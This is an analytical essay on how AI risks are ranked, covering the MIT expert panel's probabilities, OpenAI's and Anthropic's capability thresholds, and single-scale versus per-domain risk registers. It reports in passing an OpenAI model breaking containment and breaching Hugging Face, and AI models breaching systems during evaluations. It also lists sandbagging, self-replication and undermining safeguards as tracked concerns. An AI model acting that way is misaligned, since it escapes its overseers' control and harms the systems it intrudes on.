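The severity scale also implies a monetary value for human harm. The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The boundary between substantial and severe harm implies about $1 million per casualty. The Dutch bands imply €5 million per death at every boundary, and at roughly that rate $100 billion would be equivalent to about 20,000 deaths. A risk that mainly destroys wealth therefore reaches the top level much more easily than one that mainly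 kills people.

Saeri and colleagues recognise that the anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also note that experts may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. In the comments on power centralisation, for example, one expert based part of the rating on losses to investors if large companies squeezed out promising AI start-ups, whereas others might have been thinking of the loss of democratic control.

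Saeri and colleagues argue that comparing so many kinds of harm requires a common rubric, and say they adapted the best one they could find. They think a better one would require its own Delphi study to agree on the anchors. That is a reasonable defence of the effort, but it doesn't make a 17% chance of environmental catastrophe and a 17% chance of catastrophe from misalignment equally bad, and the researchers themselves advise care with direct comparisons.

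### The panel and the forecasters

Forecasting tournaments, which collect and compare probability estimates for future events, have produced much lower figures than the panel did. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone is at least 60 times as high.

Much of that gap could come from definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose report appeared in 2023, set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million for the panel. Suppose the 21.5% referred only to deaths. If a disaster that kills ten times as many people is a tenth as likely, the equivalent figure at the tournament's threshold is:

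21.5% ÷ 800 ≈ 0.03%.

This falls inside the tournaments' range. But if the probability shrinks only with the square root of the death toll, the result is:

21.5% ÷ √800 ≈ 0.8%.

That is more than twice the highest tournament figure. The definition of a mass-casualty event could therefore explain all or only part of the gap, depending on how much rarer larger disasters are. The panel could also count a financial loss or a political collapse as a catastrophe, so its figure for deaths alone must be lower than 21.5%, perhaps much lower. On the other hand, the tournament figures are for AI as a whole, while the panel's is for one risk among 24.

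The people judging the risks differ as well. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Timing may matter too. When the panel answered in late 2025, AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 report. An OpenAI model has since broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident Axios connected with the study in July 2026. A similar panel might score misalignment differently today.

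To support their figures, the researchers say that the panel's judgements agree with estimates from the forecasting platform Metaculus to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, since a forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with an estimate of 20%. The Metaculus question they cite also uses thresholds of 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which differ from the panel's. Asking forecasters the same question with the panel's own rubric would be more informative.

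For now, the probabilities deserve less trust than the broad groups in the ranking. On the web page for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" under most risk frameworks. The paper cites American guidelines for dams, but dam engineers apply such limits to a defined failure of a particular structure, whereas the paper describes its own figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. If the panel is even roughly right, the case for stronger safeguards is strong, but the comparison with dams can't establish that the panel is right.

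The risk categories overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added together. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But one event could count under several categories, and if the same events accounted for all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn against inferring a high one.

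The panel's forecasts can be checked after 2030, but only roughly. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level under business as usual, and the other six at least a 5% chance, so the expected number that reach it is at least two. Because the risks are linked, seeing none reach it would be only weak evidence that the experts had been too pessimistic. Anyone checking would also have to decide how much of each loss to attribute to AI, and whether the combined harm from five years of scams counts as a catastrophe.

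## How do AI developers decide which risks to track?

AI developers choose a few domains, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks, and set capability thresholds in each, but they mostly do not rank the risks against one another. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer commits to added safeguards. On the UK's public risk matrix, officials placed a pandemic above a heatwave. OpenAI publishes no similar ranking of its domains. One of its models can reach the "High" threshold in biology, cyber or both, and the company does not claim that reaching it is equally dangerous in each.

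The choice of domains therefore matters more than any later score. Developers test their models for the abilities they list and prepare safeguards against them. Another team may still work on an unlisted risk, but that risk has no threshold that could delay a release.

### OpenAI's five tests

The clearest published selection rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026. It works as an admission test, a condition that a risk must meet before it goes on a list at all. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it creates a risk that is:

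- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
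- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

A risk must pass all five. Unlike in a weighted sum, a high score on one test cannot make up for failing another.

None of the tests requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. A path with a one in ten chance and a path with a one in a million chance could both count as plausible, so expected harm is not a formal criterion for selection. OpenAI calls the process a "holistic risk assessment" and consults outside experts and the US government, so likelihood may still influence the result informally.

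The severity test also implies a monetary equivalent for deaths and grave injuries. If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, one death or grave injury counts as much as $100 million of damage. That is far more than the €5 million per death in the Dutch bands or the $100,000 at the top of the MIT panel's scale. A cyber attack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would fall below OpenAI's threshold. The company says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

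The OpenAI employees who apply the tests have a conflict of interest, because the tests could delay their own company's products. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. UK departments have a similar conflict of interest, but outside experts review their scores.

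### Biological weapons pass and persuasion fails

One example is the risk that someone with a basic technical background uses a model to make a known pathogen. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release. The risk is plausible because a model could help with several of these stages, for example by solving problems in the laboratory. It is measurable because OpenAI has evaluations for each stage, although good answers to questions are only indirect evidence that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. The harm could be severe, since an outbreak could easily kill thousands of people.

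The case depends most on the fourth test, whether the risk is net new. The pathogen is already known and some experts could make it without AI, so the risk is net new only because novices could not. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, so it is not instantaneous, but nobody can reverse it once the disease is passing from person to person. Vaccines and quarantine might limit the deaths but not prevent a severe outcome.

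By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria. It did not specify which criteria they fail.

Suppose a foreign state uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters before an election. The path to harm is easy to describe, and researchers can measure whether people change their minds after such a conversation. The risk is arguably net new, since nobody could have afforded that many conversations in 2021. But a manipulated election might not kill anyone, and its cost in dollars may be impossible to calculate, so the risk would probably fail the severity test. It might also fail the last test, because opinions shift gradually and opponents can respond before the vote. However, the result is hard to undo once a new government takes office.

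On this reading, persuasion fails largely because OpenAI measures severity only in casualties and money. The Dutch assessment has a criterion for damage to the democratic system, and the UK added interference in the democratic process to its register in 2026. A persuasion scenario could score highly in either country even if no one died.

OpenAI's point about society-wide solutions is stronger as an argument about who should act. Withholding one company's model would do little if the campaign could use another. But none of the five tests depends on who is best placed to prevent a harm, and the same objection would apply to some cyber attacks. OpenAI now deals with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. These measures may well reduce the harm, but they can't trigger the framework's safeguards if a future model is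 far more persuasive than the last.

### Three tracked domains and five research categories

Each tracked domain has two thresholds:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
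| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

For the first two domains, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches High. For self-improvement, a model that reaches High needs only stronger security. A model that reaches Critical in any domain also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

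OpenAI ranks Critical above High within each domain, and it also compares a few closely related threats. It prioritises evaluations of biological threats over chemical ones, and research on nuclear threats over radiological ones, because the first in each pair could be more severe. It does not compare biological threats with cyber threats in this way, which would require deciding how much financial damage is as bad as a given number of deaths.

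Self-improvement is unusual on the list because faster research does not itself injure anyone. OpenAI tracks it because new abilities and risks could emerge faster than people can identify and control them. OpenAI describes the possible consequences as hard to predict, which makes the causal path less specific than the one for persuasion. The company therefore seems to apply the first test more leniently here. Tracking self-improvement still makes sense because faster progress would leave less time to react to risks in every other domain.

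OpenAI also has five research categories, for abilities that do not meet all the tests but could still contribute to severe harm:

- working for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

For these, the company commits to developing threat models and better measurements, and may later move a category to the tracked list.

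The nuclear category shows how much the measurability test can matter. A nuclear weapon could clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI does not track the category. It reasons that weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for material and equipment affects how much a model could add to the danger. The classification problem affects only what the company can test, so the category's place on the second list is not evidence that nuclear risks are smaller.

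It is fair to require that a risk be measurable, because a threshold that nobody can measure could not reliably trigger a safeguard. But this test favours risks that researchers already know how to study, and a company could keep a risk off its main list by never funding the research that would make it measurable. The research categories reduce this problem, provided that OpenAI does the research and acts on the results.

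A developer can track a risk but set its threshold in the wrong place. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the 2025 thresholds, especially for cyber, because cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, protection against a model acting on its own would also come too late. The post adds that the framework contains little about the evaluations, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

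### After a model reached Critical

OpenAI faced that last problem in the summer of 2026. In August, it announced that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber. A separate, unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face's systems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

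On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework had therefore identified a dangerous ability, but the company had to decide much of its response after the model existed.

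The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring, security and training more than the choice of risk domains. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treated this as a goal it had not yet reached and was still working on a framework to codify the new practices.

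This responds to a weakness in rules that apply mainly at release. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds:

- Models could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
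- Models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields that affect international security.

The third threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. A model that only answers questions from the public has few chances to sabotage anything. The same model could cross the threshold if a developer let it write the code that trains its successor. OpenAI puts related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, in its research categories, so the two companies disagree about whether misalignment is ready to be a separate domain.

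Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyber attacks, although Free Press Journal reports that the company found its models had breached real systems during evaluations. A cyber attack could still fall under the policy if a misaligned model used it for sabotage, but a criminal using a model to rob a bank would not meet any of the four thresholds. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage policy and research on effects on society. Unlike OpenAI, it does not define the most severe harms by a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

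Ease of measurement also influences this list. The research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research because it expects models to be relatively strong in that field and finds it easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly, which is similar to OpenAI's reason for tracking self-improvement.

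Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions and the reasons for them. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two to clarify when it would need stronger safeguards. In May 2026, it rewrote the threshold for new weapons to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. The current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

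The February 2026 rewrite changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also presents the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

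*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

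### How fast is too fast?

OpenAI and Anthropic both track AI research, but their thresholds are far apart. Anthropic's is met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Its example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these count as a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means achieving two such years of progress in one:

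9 × 9 = 81.

One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or five times the rate. Applied to Anthropic's example, that would be:

9⁵ ≈ 59,000.

The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but progress could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of this one. Each company also has an alternative test based on whether AI can do the work of its researchers. Models would meet Anthropic's test if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

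These rates are hard to measure while progress is under way. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

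Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's research as a whole.

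The difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an external review. Version 3.4 requires one if a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If the company has crossed the threshold but no individual model has, the wording leaves room to argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic can still commission a review, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one.

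### Google DeepMind and the EU's fixed list

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds by domain, which the company calls critical capability levels. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, which makes similar products, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier, when it dropped persuasion from its own framework for severe harm.

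The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves developers less freedom to choose. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter combines two methods. Providers of the most capable models must look for risks that their own model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. They must also assess four risks in every case:

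- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over AI
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation.

The table compares the Code with OpenAI's 2025 framework, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Required |
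| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research category | No threshold | Threshold | Required |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Threshold | Required |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed separately |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Research categories | Threshold | Threshold | Required |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Threshold | Required |

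A fixed list prevents a company from dropping a domain because it fails an internal test. The list can become outdated, so the Code also requires companies to search for other risks. That search depends on the company's judgement, and a developer with little interest in finding a fifth risk may not look very hard. Regulators can more easily check whether a company has assessed a listed risk, such as manipulation, than whether it should have identified an unlisted one.

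Developers can keep their own risk lists and address the legal ones separately. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company may therefore assess manipulation even if its own framework doesn't include it.

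### Estimating the risk directly

Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could help cause harm, but not how much harm to expect. The alternative is to estimate probabilities and harms, as a national assessment does. Suppose 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the model adds:

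50 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

If safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting any help, the figure falls to 50. The model's underlying ability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone can't distinguish them. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards in a second step, but it requires them to "sufficiently minimize" that risk without setting a numerical limit. A limit would show how good the safeguards need to be, and would let a company compare the benefit of better biological safeguards with that of better cyber defences.

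The objection is that nobody knows the inputs well. If the rise in each group's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.02 to 2 percentage points, the model would add between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths a year before safeguards. The gap between the MIT panel and forecasting tournaments suggests that experts can produce very different probabilities, even if part of the gap comes from differing definitions. A company that chose its own inputs from such wide ranges could justify almost any release. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model can complete a particular task.

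Estimates are therefore more useful for setting a threshold and the strength of the safeguards behind it than as the only test for a release. A developer could publish its assumptions and show which ones would change the decision, so that outside experts could argue about specific inputs. In the example, the number of groups and the chance of success matter equally, because halving either would halve the result.

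Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. In its revision log, it describes these reports as quantifying risk, but in the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it grades the main claims about misalignment in words. For example, it rates severe and pervasive undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

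Readers have to guess what such phrases mean before they can combine them. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 70%, so the chance that no one stops such a model is 30% to 50%. If the model would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 0.3% (1% × 30%) and 2.5% (5% × 50%). Two readers could accept every claim in the report and still have estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of eight.

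## Should risks compete on one scale, or should each domain have reserved places?

The UK government puts floods, terrorist attacks and epidemics on a single matrix, while AI developers set thresholds in each domain and rarely compare risks across domains. Anyone making a shortlist has to choose between these approaches. A single-scale ranking fills every place using one common score. Under a per-domain quota, each domain has a fixed number of places, and risks compete only with others in the same domain.

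### The case for one scale

A disaster's domain does not matter to the people it harms. Suppose a shortlist has two places and three candidates: two biological risks with 1,000 and 800 expected deaths, and a cyber risk with 50. Reserving one place for each domain would drop the biological risk with 800 expected deaths and keep the cyber risk with 50. Listing the larger biological risk would not help the people who might die from the other one.

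A common scale also makes decisions easier to challenge. The UK government assesses every risk on its register with the same scales and terms so that businesses and emergency planners can compare threats and set priorities. If a department wants its risk on a shortlist, it has to show that the risk is larger than the one it would replace. Under a quota, the department only has to show that its risk is larger than others in the same domain, and nobody has to explain why the eighth-worst health risk matters less than the worst transport risk.

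A government that keeps separate lists still compares domains when it divides its budget between them. If the last £1 million spent on one domain saves five lives and the last £1 million spent on another saves one, the government is in effect valuing lives in the second domain five times as highly. It may have a good reason, but people are more likely to ask for it if both figures appear together.

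Supporters of a single scale can also cite ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Saeri and colleagues read it as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The 2018 edition is less specific. Organisations choose their own criteria, compare each risk with them to decide where to act, and weigh the benefits of each possible action against the cost and effort. They don't have to score every kind of harm on a single scale or set budgets in proportion to risk. The standard supports consistent criteria, but an organisation could apply them to four lists as well as to one.

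### The case for reserved places

Some harms can't be convincingly measured in a common unit. The severity scale from the Delphi survey of AI risks, published in full by MIT FutureTech, has five levels, each of which equates ten kinds of harm. Level 2, "minor", includes election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns, and property damage of $10,000 to $1 million. Level 4, "severe", includes both a privacy breach that affects more than a million people and a disaster that kills up to a million.

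Few people would accept those exchange rates, and even a better scale would need some that many people reject. The researchers also told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. As under any rule that takes the maximum, a risk that causes several kinds of harm therefore scores no higher than one that causes only the worst of them. If a register reserved a place for threats to democracy, a government could at least list such a threat without first putting a dollar value on an election.

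A second problem is that estimates have larger errors in some domains than in others. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has a record that can partly anchor estimates, while experts disagreed more about risks with no such history, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Large errors push some risks to the top of a list by chance. Suppose two domains contain ten risks each, all with a true probability of 10%. The estimates have normally distributed random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in the well-studied domain and 5 points in the poorly studied one. About four of the five highest estimates will come from the poorly studied domain.

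Statisticians can correct for this without a quota by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving unreliable estimates further:

adjusted estimate = average + r × (estimate − average),

where r is the variance of the true probabilities divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true probabilities instead vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, r is 0.9 in the well-studied domain and about 0.26 in the other. A well-studied risk estimated at 15% then becomes 14.5%, while a poorly studied one estimated at 20% becomes 12.6%, so their order reverses.

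The correction works for random errors if someone can estimate their size, but it can't remove a bias shared by all the specialists in a domain. A quota limits the effect of such a bias. If every weapons specialist is too pessimistic, weapons risks still get only the places reserved for them.

Reserved places also suit organisations whose staff have specialised skills. If epidemics filled a government's shortlist, its flood engineers could not work as epidemiologists for a year, and they would still need to know which floods to work on. This argument is weaker for AI, because the Delphi panel gave the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, high responsibility for nearly all 24 risks. Even so, these bodies would need different people for different risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that model safeguards cannot solve problems such as concentrated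 power, which call for competition policy and labour protections.

Finally, a quota stops one domain from filling the list. A domain could fill it because its risks are the most dangerous, but also because a recent disaster has made them easy to imagine, or because its compilers have split one hazard into several entries. But with a quota, departments may start to argue about classification. If a risk ranks third in a crowded health domain, its owner has an incentive to call it a societal risk.

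### Weaker ways to protect a domain

A government that wants to keep every domain in view has options short of a strict quota.

| Form | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict quota | A fixed number of places for each domain | One place for each of seven AI domains |
| Minimum coverage | At least one entry or assessment for each named domain, with no upper limit | The four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's code of practice |
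| Separate lists | Risks on one list do not compete with those on another | The UK's acute and chronic risks |
| Themed chapters | Readers can find all the risks on a subject together | The chapters of the UK register |

Grouping risks into themed chapters doesn't change which ones make the shortlist, so no risk is displaced, but a domain whose risks never reach the shortlist gets no help.

Separate lists have larger effects. The UK government distinguishes acute risks, which are single emergencies such as a major fire, from chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI are chronic risks, and the government assesses them with a different method. Assessors therefore don't have to estimate the likelihood of a slow decline as if it were a single event. But readers can't tell from the two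 lists whether antimicrobial resistance deserves more money than floods. The government partly links the lists by requiring the owner of each acute risk to show how chronic risks affect it.

### Four rankings at the US Environmental Protection Agency

In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separated risks differently, by type of harm. For its report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 EPA managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to global warming. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and welfare effects such as damage to property and crops, and did not combine the four rankings.

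This differs from a per-domain quota because the EPA made separate lists for different kinds of harm instead of dividing the problems into groups. It considered all 31 problems for each list, so a problem that caused several kinds of harm could rank high on more than one. Comparing pesticides with radon as causes of cancer was difficult but had a meaningful answer, and the participants did not have to decide how many cancers were equivalent to a lost wetland.

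No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Radon ranked near the top for cancer but low for ecological damage. Global warming and the physical alteration of rivers and wetlands ranked high for ecological damage but low for health. A combined ranking would have depended heavily on how the lists were weighted, and readers would not have seen this from the final order.

Data were often poor, and the participants then relied on their own judgement. They also assessed the risks that remained under existing controls, so a low rank could mean that a programme was keeping the risk down. Cutting that programme because of the low rank might have increased the risk again.

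Even without a combined ranking, the agency learned that its priorities matched public concern more closely than they matched its experts' rankings. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which the experts generally ranked medium or low, and little into indoor air pollution, which they ranked high for health. One reason was that Congress had passed laws on waste sites and given the agency much less authority over air inside homes.

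In 1990, the EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed this work in *Reducing Risk*. It recommended that the agency direct its efforts to the greatest opportunities for reducing risk and give ecological damage as much weight as harm to health. Many states later ran their own comparative exercises. But the EPA's laws still committed much of its budget to particular programmes, which limited how much money the agency could move in response to any ranking.

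The board's two recommendations address different problems. Finding the greatest opportunities is largely a question of fact, whereas how much ecological damage matters relative to health is a question of values. Using four rankings keeps these questions separate, but someone else still has to decide how to weigh ecological damage against health.

### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has faced a similar question in allocating its own money. Holden Karnofsky explained its approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he argued for putting significant resources behind each worldview the organisation found plausible, instead of everything behind the one with the highest expected value. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that animals'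 suffering matters nearly as much as people's.

The alternative is to put all the worldviews on one scale, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose a funder is 99% confident that only people alive today matter and 1% confident that future generations matter just as much. A grant to fight malaria does 100 units of good on either view. A grant to reduce the risk of human extinction does 10 units if only living people count and 1,000,000 if future generations do. The expected value of the extinction grant is:

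(0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10,010 units.

That is about 100 times the value of the malaria grant, so the funder would give everything to a cause it is 99% sure is worse. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Others take it as a sign that the worldviews' units are not comparable, which would make the calculation meaningless.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for dividing the money. The best grants in any field run out, so spending tends to achieve less as it grows. Working in several fields also builds knowledge that would be useful if the funder changed its mind. More philosophically, he argued that people with different worldviews would plausibly agree to share the money if they bargained before knowing which of them would control it. Each would prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing.

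Fixed shares require somebody to decide how many worldviews there are and how much each gets, and splitting one worldview into two could double its budget. They can also waste money. If the animal welfare share has run out of good grants while the global health share has many left, a transfer might look better from both points of view.

For risk registers, the argument supports reserving money for kinds of harm that people weigh differently much more strongly than it supports reserving money for domains. Biological and cyber attacks can both kill people, and someone who cares only about deaths has no moral reason to reserve a share for each. But much of the harm from discrimination is unfair treatment, and people disagree about how to weigh that against deaths or money. The argument justifies a separate share for a domain only if most of the domain's harm is of a kind that the common scale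 measures badly.

### One place per domain in the AI survey

The Delphi survey's results provide a way to test a quota. MIT sorts the 24 risks into seven domains on its web page about the study, and the five risks with the highest mean severity come from four of those domains.

| Domain | Number of risks | In the top five by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | None |
| Privacy and security | 2 | None |
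| Misinformation | 2 | False information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics; power centralisation |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities |

Chance could explain the three missing domains without any bias in the scale. Five risks drawn at random would cover only 3.8 domains on average, and would miss all three of these domains about 15% of the time. The two largest domains contain half of the risks, so they would take about half of the places even if severity were unrelated to domain.

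The five risks that the panel named most often as concerns come from the same four domains. The five with the highest probability of catastrophe come from only three. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remain above 10%, and three of them are in the socioeconomic and environmental domain. False information, which represents its domain in the table, falls to 7% with those mitigations, according to PPC Land.

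Reserving one place per domain would add one risk each from discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, and human–computer interaction. If risks were ranked by severity, power centralisation would lose its place, although it scores almost the same as competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics would lose its place instead if risks were ranked by probability of catastrophe.

A seven-place list shows the quota's drawback more fully. A single scale based on probability of catastrophe would choose the panel's top three risks (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation), followed by misalignment, environmental harm, competitive dynamics and governance failure. The quota would keep the top three but replace the other four with risks from domains not represented. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of listed risks that reach the catastrophic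 level, even if the risks are linked. For the single-scale list, it is about 1.25.

The probabilities on the quota list must add up to between about 0.93 and 1.17. The top three risks contribute 0.605. None of the four newcomers can exceed governance failure's 14%, which sets the upper limit. For the lower limit, the most probable misinformation risk is at least 12.8%, and all 24 risks are at least 5%. Only six of the 24 are below 10%, and the other three newly represented domains contain seven risks between them, so at least one of those seven must reach 10%. If the panel's probabilities are right, the quota list therefore covers between about 0.1 and 0.3 fewer expected catastrophes than a list ranked on one scale.

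In return, the list would include harms that are already happening. One panellist who rated unfair discrimination gave a 70% probability to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and zero to catastrophe. That answer has a mean severity of 3.3, close to the fifth-ranked risk's 3.44. If most experts on discrimination answered like this, the risk would rank well on a single scale of mean severity but last on a single scale of the probability of catastrophe.

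The risks added by reserving places for each domain also matter more to some users of the list than to others. Saeri and colleagues highlight health care's high vulnerability to loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance on AI. These risks belong to the three domains missing from the top five by severity. A health ministry that copied the top five would miss all three, although a ranking made for health care would serve it better than a general list with reserved places.

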